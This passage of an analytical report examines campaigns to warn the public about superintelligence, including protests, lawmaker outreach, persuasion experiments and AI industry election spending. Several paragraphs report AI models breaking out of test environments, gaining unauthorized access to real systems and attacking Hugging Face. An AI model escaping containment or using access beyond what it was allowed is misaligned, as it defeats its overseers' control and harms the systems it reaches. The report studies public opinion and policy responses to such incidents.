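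None of these figures measure whether anyone changed their mind. 80,000 Hours thinks an hour of viewing could be worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in traditional media, tried to include persuasion in an estimate he made in response to Abramovitch and Chen. He put the group's reach at 254 minutes per dollar and its lasting converts at about 1.8 million people. But he mostly estimated the audience from newspaper and magazine circulation, and conceded that the estimate may be too high. His 22% conversion rate came from surveys of people who had been shown the material, and the rate could be quite different among people who happen across an article. In Wilson's pilot study, 79% of 100 participants said a short text had made them more concerned, but the study had no control group.

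### Protests and hunger strikes

Protesters seek news coverage and try to make a company's staff uncomfortable about their work. PauseAI, a group that organizes demonstrations, promotes the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London.

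Neither company stopped developing more powerful models, though that is a lot to expect from a handful of people. Protests could still bring in new members or encourage a doubtful employee to speak up, but these effects are much harder to count than views. Of the methods covered here, protest has the weakest evidence on all three measures.

### Meeting legislators

ControlAI also tries to influence decisions more directly by asking individual lawmakers for meetings. Its staff explain the risk of extinction and request a public statement of support. Volunteers and supporters add pressure by writing to their own representatives.

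ControlAI started its outreach to UK lawmakers in December 2024 with no contacts in parliament, and by May 2026 it had 125 supporters among them. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) reports that about three full-time staff did most of this work. Members of Torchbearer Community wrote the paper and declare a conflict of interest, since their group collaborates with ControlAI, which commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) independently reported in July that more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign.

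The Torchbearer members call this one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British history, but their own data make that less clear, because two of the rival campaigns in the comparison counted only members of parliament (MPs). Of this campaign's 125 legislators, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures and the other 93 are split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, so about 46 are MPs.

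| Campaign | Lawmakers | Of whom MPs | Duration in months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, on climate and nature | 246 | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, on a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, on a climate law | 412 | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

By this measure ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and well behind the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. But it had a harder job, because few British politicians had heard of the risk, whereas most voters already wanted a referendum on the EU when the People's Pledge began. The Big Ask only asked MPs to add their names to a parliamentary motion, and it had far more staff than ControlAI. ControlAI's progress was therefore impressive for its size and subject, but not exceptionally fast.

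The meetings seem to persuade lawmakers. About 48.5% of those who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject, so the rate would likely fall if ControlAI met all of them. Emails from the public have been much less effective. UK subscribers sent over 10,000, and the Torchbearer members credit these with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

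The lawmakers signed a statement which notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and which warns that superintelligence would compromise security. It calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but not for a ban. ControlAI itself wants a global prohibition, which some of the 125 might well refuse to support.

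Some parliamentary activity has followed, including two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by May. In Canada, where one ControlAI staff member has met about 100 lawmakers, parliament held hearings on superintelligence. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) credits ControlAI's work for those hearings. Lawmakers made a modest kind of decision by choosing to spend time on the subject, but these debates and hearings do not bind any AI company.

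Governments hear much more from the AI industry and its allies than from groups like ControlAI. The Torchbearer members counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. They found about one with ControlAI, which concentrates on ordinary members of parliament. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026.

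ControlAI thinks money is the main constraint. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that this sum would give ControlAI "a concrete chance" of achieving an international ban within a few years. When they posted the plan on the forum LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a reader objected that the only support for the 10% was a footnote saying the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. The reader withdrew the complaint after the authors changed the title. The signatures of 125 sympathetic British lawmakers are little evidence for the estimate, because securing a treaty that binds the United States and China is a very different task.

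### September 2026

The biggest burst of attention so far came in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence the week before the most famous warning, and Sanders spoke about the bill just after the warning.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied in advance that this was marketing, and there is some evidence for his denial. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up shares that he would have started to own after six, according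 to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026).

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mint reported more than 125 million views. "Views" is probably the better description, because one person who sees a post three times may count as three views, and someone who scrolls past it may count as one.

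Colleagues soon backed Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger called the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also agreed, according to Common Dreams. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI spoke more generally, calling the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" and saying that no single company or country could solve the problem. On September 9 Sanders cited the warnings as a reason for Congress to act.

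Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that month in favor of slower development. He had already signed a statement in July called *Pacing the Frontier*, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) summarizes the statement as saying that society may need the option of gaining time to deal with emerging risks, but that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Coxon had a similar complaint, that Anthropic understood the stakes but was trapped in the race.

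On September 29 President Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the one-page agreement, each company should set up controls to monitor its models, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee these measures (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, 2026). The government can't enforce the accord, though the signatories left open the possibility of making it law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) read the terms as permission to press ahead.

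### Campaigns, insiders or incidents?

Coxon's posts got more than ten times as many views in a few days as the most successful campaign video got in over a year, and no campaign paid for them. The difference in time spent may be much smaller. People had watched the *AI 2027* video for 84 million minutes by the end of 2025. Views of Coxon's post would have had to average about 40 seconds to match that, and most people scroll faster. But news outlets around the world then repeated the warning, which rarely happens with a sponsored video.

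Incidents involving AI agents had already made the warning more believable. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, a clear change of decision that resulted from the incidents rather than from any campaign. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* (2026) quotes Coxon as crediting one such incident, the attack on the AI model host Hugging Face, with making it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace.

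Campaigners still deserve some of the credit, though it's hard to say how much. Sanders had appeared in a viral video with Ladish about superhuman AI months earlier, and he and Casar proposed their bill before Coxon resigned. This suggests that campaigners and sympathetic politicians had a policy ready when public attention increased. It doesn't show that the campaigners caused the bill, since Sanders had his own reasons to distrust large technology companies. The older strategy of persuading elites may also have mattered. It helped bring many people who worry about extinction into the laboratories, and some of the insiders who spoke up in September might not have been there without it.

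The accord looks more like a response to the incidents than to the campaigns. One provision is that AI systems should not hack or access technical systems unintentionally, which is very close to what had gone wrong over the summer. The accord contains neither the pause nor the ban that Sanders and the campaign groups had asked for.

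## Do warnings about superintelligence change minds, and does the change last?

Researchers test whether a warning worries people by questioning them before and after they receive it, or by comparing people who read a warning with people who read something else.

### A talk at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared an audience's opinions before and after a Harvard event on March 11, 2026, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

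In both surveys, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Newcomers changed their estimates the most.

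| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 60% represents nine newcomers and the 20% represents two experts, far too few to show that such an event makes experts less worried. The pattern across the first three rows is more reliable, and it makes sense because people who already knew the arguments had less to learn from hearing them again. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who had just changed their minds may have decided they hadn't known much before.

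The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The change in answers might therefore be much larger or smaller among people who would never have come. But this selection can't explain the change itself, because the same people answered before and after the talk.

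The study also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without hearing the warning. That matters less than usual because little else could have changed the audience's minds in an hour, so the event almost certainly caused the change in answers. The survey can't show whether the arguments persuaded people or whether some attendees felt they ought to move towards the speaker's view, although the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, some of them perhaps because the talk didn't interest them. If none of them changed their estimate, the share who raised it would be 29 of 129, or 22%, instead of 33%.

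### Reported change and measured change

Wilson's pilot study, in which 79% of 100 Americans reported more concern, looks much more dramatic. The participants, 20 of whom were Wilson's friends and relatives, each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts on catastrophic risks from AI and then said how it had affected their concern. Of the 100, 21% said they were much more concerned, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

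Wilson did not measure people's concern before they read the text. Afterwards, they had to remember their earlier opinion, compare it with their current one and report the difference. People are not very good at this, and the question itself implies that the text should have had some effect. Someone who would have given 6 out of 10 both before and after could honestly tick "more concerned" because they had just spent three minutes thinking about a catastrophe. The answer also doesn't show how much anyone's concern changed.

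AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling in 2024, with about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, said how compelling it was, and then estimated the probability again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

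In the first round, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, often while calling the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised it. From people's reactions alone, AI Impacts would have concluded that the arguments were working. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, framed as a reason AI might threaten humanity but claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it third most compelling, but it was third worst at raising estimates, so the measured changes were at least a somewhat better guide than the ratings.

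Some of the change in these polls is probably noise, since people asked the same question twice often give slightly different answers. Noise alone would produce roughly equal numbers of rises and falls, which is close to what AI Impacts found. The Harvard audience's 29 rises and 6 falls are much too lopsided to be explained that way.

### Experiments with a comparison group

The best early experiment is described in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). The blogger Scott Alexander assigned more than 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date, which is close to random. Four essays were about the risk from AI. The fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo. Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, and each group that read about the risk ended up more concerned than the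 placebo group.

A placebo group doesn't rule out the possibility that readers agreed out of politeness. Readers could mostly tell whether their essay was trying to persuade them, and one commenter suspected that they were agreeing with an author they liked. Alexander asked only half the sample for a rating beforehand, so the rest had no earlier number to raise. Both halves gave similar results, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely but doesn't rule out a general willingness to go along with the essay.

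*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used larger and more varied samples. Its three experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, balanced for gender and ideology. One randomly chosen group saw five news headlines about existential risk, each with an opening paragraph. Other groups saw material about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw nothing. The existential risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5.

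These results are similar in size to Alexander's. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 10 is about 6% of the scale's length, and 0.25 to 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 6% or 7%. The questions weren't the same, so the match may be partly luck. Still, a long essay seems to have changed people's views little more than a handful of headlines did.

Tests without a control group tend to find larger effects. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed articles and videos from outlets such as CNN and The Economist to seven groups of 50 Americans. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item, and the average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The Observatory also asked people to list three likely causes of human extinction, and between about 30% and 52% mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher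 afterwards. This last result is weak evidence that people changed their minds, because those who have just seen a report on AI and extinction are likely to think of AI when asked what might cause extinction.

A more recent test suggests that a warning can change some opinions without changing closely related ones. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little effect. They also gave a separate group excerpts from three alarming articles and analyzed 97 of these readers. The readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if the reading had an effect than if it had none. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but this evidence is weaker because the questions about testing were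 different before and after the reading. The result was inconclusive on whether humans would lose control of AI, the question closest to superintelligence.

| Study | People | Comparison group | Average change after the warning | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 3,627 | Unrelated essay | +0.5 in concern (1 to 10) | One month |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 350 | None | +0.7 to +1.5 in concern (0 to 10) | None |
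| Hoes and Gilardi, experiments 1 and 3 | 7,800 | No headlines | +0.25 to +0.28 in AI's perceived capability (1 to 5) | None |
| AI Impacts, main round | 500 | Argument about music | +1.3 points in probability | None |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | None | +6 points in probability | None |

### How long the effect lasts

Only Alexander followed up with participants. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and the groups that had read about AI risk were still more concerned than the placebo group. But only 2,347 of the 3,627 participants returned. If those who dropped out had lost all their added concern, the remaining effect would be about 43% of the original, not 67%.

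A month is not long for a campaign meant to influence an election or a treaty, and research on persuasion in general suggests that much less of the effect would remain after a year. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers measured people's attitudes after a conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

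These results are compatible with Alexander's. If a warning lost a third of its remaining effect every month, 13% would be left after five months and 2% after ten. Nobody has measured whether the effect of warnings about superintelligence fades faster or more slowly than that of most persuasion. It might last longer, because the warnings introduce some people to an idea they had never considered, or fade faster, because people encounter few reminders of extinction in daily life.

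Outside an experiment, people can hear the same warning many times, so it may not matter much if the effect of any one exposure fades. The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked the share of people who, without prompting, name AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. It was about 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, and 24% in a later survey. The Observatory reported 34% in a 2026 update and tentatively attributed the latest rise to faster AI progress, that summer's incidents and the news coverage they received. Concern has been less steady. YouGov's measure of it fell between 2023 and the end of 2024, so people seem to remember that AI is supposed to be dangerous for longer than they stay worried about it.

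### Which messages and messengers work better

It is hard to show that one text about AI risk works better than another. Alexander found no significant differences among the four essays. In Wilson's pilot, a story about humans gradually losing control did best and an explanation of how AI pursues goals too literally did worst, but with about 25 people per text, this could easily be chance. Wilson calls the effect on concern moderate, but cites a statistic that measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much reading any of them changed people's concern.

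AI Impacts found a similar ordering. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as competition moving too fast or people misusing powerful tools, raised estimates more than arguments about AI as a rival species. An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. Neither study is strong evidence alone, but both suggest that people find gradual, familiar failures easier to believe.

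Counterarguments may matter more than the choice of argument. In the first round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and most people who changed their estimates lowered them. After it removed the objections, estimates rose on average. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections and estimates still rose, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. A warning that works only when nobody disagrees with it won't be much use in a political fight, where the other side will have its own messages, which can also work. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation.

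The evidence on whether the messenger matters is mixed. In the Existential Risk Observatory's tests, over 80% of viewers and readers had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% for two items from Fox News. The Fox items also raised concern the least. But the Fox video raised estimates of extinction risk by about 8 points, twice as much as one of the two Time articles. The items differed in content as well as source, so these tests can't isolate the effect of the source. A proper test would show people the same article under different logos.

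Warnings from company leaders seem to persuade only part of the public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

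For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them. Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no figures. It had also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The result is still believable, because a real event counters the objection that nothing like this has ever happened.

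### The case for starting with nearer harms

Some campaigners think it is a mistake to lead with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and become defensive when made to. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid self-improvement by AI feels unrealistic to them. And they engage most with dangers they can connect to their own lives, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The paper also reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the open letters of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, amid heavy news coverage of chatbots and suicide.

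They tested this view in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of 18 messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, those about children did well whatever the wording, and those about existential risk ranked last.

This is good evidence about which messages people prefer, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction fail. People had to choose between messages, so some theme had to come last even if every message works. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether anyone signed anything. The explanation based on fear of death also fits badly with the Existential Risk Observatory's results, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky's extremely blunt article in Time raised estimates of extinction the most, by 11 points.

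In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may therefore be a better subject than jobs for a campaign to get people to contact their representatives.

Engagious recommends using both kinds of message, starting with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, followed by the Hugging Face incident, then catastrophe, and finally specific laws. The idea is that being right about problems listeners already see will make a speaker more believable about ones they don't. Engagious never tested the same material in a different order, so it is unclear whether the order matters. In the first round, participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign that only wants those policies may not need to convince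 anyone that superintelligence could kill them. A campaign to ban superintelligence probably does, because a law about data centers or chatbots for children could pass without affecting superintelligence.

A message about nearer harms can also be less accurate than one about extinction. In March 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research tested an advertisement which said that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and measured how far it moved voters towards Democratic candidates. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the figure has no credible basis. Message tests measure how persuasive a claim is, so a false claim can score well.

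### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics want to talk about nearer harms because they think those are the real problem. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. A House of Lords committee also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

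The simplest version of the argument is that attention, money and legislative time are limited, so whatever goes to a speculative catastrophe is unavailable for problems that are already hurting people, such as biased hiring software, deepfake pornography and misinformation. A second version is that the warnings help AI companies. On this view, they attract investment because a technology that could end the world must be extremely powerful, and they make technology executives look like the people to consult about regulation.

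*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the second version. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the warnings, so the warnings may not have caused the investment. More investment also wouldn't necessarily reduce efforts to address present harms. The paper accepts that executives who argue for self-regulation could distract from those harms, but doubts that talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

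Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, which would lead them to rate those harms as less serious. In the first experiment, people who had just read about extinction instead rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did, by 0.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, the increase was 0.12 and was no longer significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested.

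One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After the correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. Together, the experiments make a large distraction effect on individuals unlikely. In every group of the third experiment, people also rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

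But the critics were mostly worried about institutions, which a survey experiment can't test. A respondent can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a foundation can't spend the same money on both, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines at a single sitting, whereas editors and legislators have heard these arguments for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

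Testing that would require records of what institutions did, such as how much grant funding, news coverage and parliamentary time they gave to each kind of harm before and after a burst of warnings like those of May 2023 or September 2026. Even then, it would be hard to know what would have happened without the warnings. For example, much of the money technology donors have spent on existential risk might never have gone to research on biased software. The elections of November 2026 offer a little evidence against the critics, because candidates were still campaigning on AI's present harms two months after the most widely seen warning of extinction so far.

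## What keeps the public from forming an accurate picture?

People can worry about superintelligence and still be badly informed about it. A well-informed person would know which facts are settled, such as that several companies are trying to build it, and which questions are still open, including how dangerous it would be. Seth Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) drew mostly on psychology and the disputes over tobacco and global warming, because there was almost no research on false beliefs about superintelligence.

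### Corrected falsehoods stay in memory

People often keep using information after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The standard demonstration is a story about a warehouse fire, which Johnson and Seifert used in 1994. Connor Desai and Reimers repeated the experiment online with 78 Americans (*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, 2018).

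Participants read 15 short messages about the fire. The sixth implied that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in the building. Most participants later read a correction saying there had been no paint or gas, and some of them also learned that the real cause was arson. Everyone then answered questions such as what might have caused the fumes, and the researchers counted how often participants blamed paint or gas.

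People who read the correction blamed paint or gas less often than people who didn't. But across experiments of this kind, people who read a correction still rely on the false information more than people who never saw that information, even when they remember the correction.

How often people still refer to a false claim after acknowledging its correction depends heavily on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, 50% to 81% of each group that read about a fire acknowledged the correction but still referred to the false cause at least once. In the groups that read about a van crash, only 18% to 25% did.

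One explanation is that people prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. A December 2025 review, *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, therefore recommends corrections that supply a new explanation along with the denial. For example, someone who thinks AI could harm us only if it became conscious and angry may need to hear how a system could do harm by pursuing a goal that people obstruct. This example applies the theory to AI, but nobody in these experiments read about AI. False beliefs about superintelligence might persist after a correction, as the belief about the paint and gas did, or fade, as the belief about the van crash did.

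### Beliefs people would rather keep

People also judge new information by how well it fits what they already believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The best evidence comes from views on global warming. Most people who reject the science also think government regulation of industry is generally bad. They could accept the science and still oppose regulation without contradiction, but the science threatens their wider view, so they look for reasons to doubt it.

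Baum suggests that superintelligence threatens two even more basic beliefs: that humans control their tools, and that we are capable and useful. The second is hard to feel if a computer will soon do everything better. Psychologists have found that people become more open to unwelcome information after recalling how they live up to their own values, so Baum proposes pairing messages about superintelligence with reminders of this kind.

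Researchers have studied whether present-day AI threatens people's self-worth. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title after asking people whether ChatGPT made them question their competence. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) had people imagine checking a loan application with either an AI or a human colleague. They took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, and the study ruled out a threat to self-worth as the reason. Neither study was about a machine that outdoes humans at everything.

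The polls weigh against a strong version of the argument about control. Most American voters already expect humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, so they don't seem to be defending a belief that humans will stay in charge. Political motives may become more important. Baum advised keeping AI nonpartisan and was encouraged that early bills in Congress had sponsors from both parties, but liberals are now clearly more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. If the gap grows, people may start to judge claims about superintelligence by which party makes them, as many do with claims about climate change.

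### Balance and the Terminator

Journalists try to be fair by covering both sides of an issue. When the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, this produces false balance. Coverage of tobacco and global warming often gave equal standing to people who denied the evidence, some of whom had an obvious conflict of interest.

Experts disagree about the danger of superintelligence, so a story that presents two sides is often accurate. Balance would be misleading on a settled point, for example if a program gave equal time to the claim that nobody is trying to build human-level AI. A more common problem may be which sides are chosen. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* complains that only two opinions are reaching the public: that AI has a good chance of killing us all, and that anyone who says so is marketing. Readers who saw only those two would never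 learn that some people think the risk is real but impossible to put a number on. This complaint is one newsletter's impression and isn't based on a count of articles.

Science fiction imagery is another obstacle. Baum thinks that putting pictures of the Terminator on news stories encourages people to treat the whole subject as fiction, and quotes an expert who says it annoys people on every side of the debate. Jacobin was still doing this in 2026, when it illustrated *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, an article that calls extinction a fantasy, with a still from *Terminator 2*. Baum cites no experiment on how such pictures affect readers. They could make the danger more memorable, but they would still mislead, because the serious argument doesn't depend on robots hating people.

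### What the industry spent on the 2026 elections

For decades, tobacco and fossil fuel companies spread falsehoods about their products to avoid regulation. In 2018, Baum saw only "hints" of this from AI companies but thought their profits could pay for much more. The industry's best-documented political spending since then has been on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

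Two networks have dominated congressional races. The figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Started | August 2025 | Some months later |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million |
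| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Aim | One national approach to AI rules | Stricter government oversight |

Anthropic did not allow its donations to be used for election work. Meta separately planned to put $65 million into state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

Leading the Future says it wants "a smart national regulatory framework". *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them. Leading the Future's affiliated non-profit has opposed state regulation and urged Congress to override it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

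The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost in June. The networks then became much more cautious, and Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. The caution brought little success, since most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed went on to lose, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), but it was a bad year for Republicans in general.

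Voters may have learned very little about AI from this spending. Leading the Future planned from the start to advertise on subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. An advertisement about immigration can't convince anyone that superintelligence is safe, but it can keep voters from knowing why technology investors care who represents them. So can the more than $30 million that Leading the Future sent through newly created Delaware companies, an arrangement that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. The spending therefore looks like a poor explanation for mistaken beliefs about superintelligence, and a better one for why a candidate might hesitate to propose the rules that most voters say they want.

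### Do companies play down the danger?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Townhall's *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (2026) reproduces his posts.

The companies' public record only partly fits Coxon's claim. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, and both companies disclosed their models' break-outs in the summer of 2026. A company determined to hide the danger would have done neither. But some staff have given estimates far more alarming than that statement, which contains no number. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collects several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The highest is from Marcus Williams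 of OpenAI, who reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These estimates are compatible with Coxon's claim but can't confirm it, because the most worried employees are probably the most likely to speak, and outsiders have no record of what executives say in private.

There is better evidence that companies have avoided talking about the products they already sell. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to Congress that the government license AI systems, but "not for what these models are capable of today". Questions about privacy and copyright went largely unanswered. That year's voluntary commitments between the White House and AI developers likewise covered only models more powerful than any that existed then. In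 these cases, emphasizing a future danger made it easier for the companies to say little about current ones.

### Do companies and campaigners exaggerate it?

Other critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction advertise a powerful product, and Jacobin makes the same case from the left. Critics also claim that the companies exaggerate because they want regulations so demanding that only the largest firms could comply.

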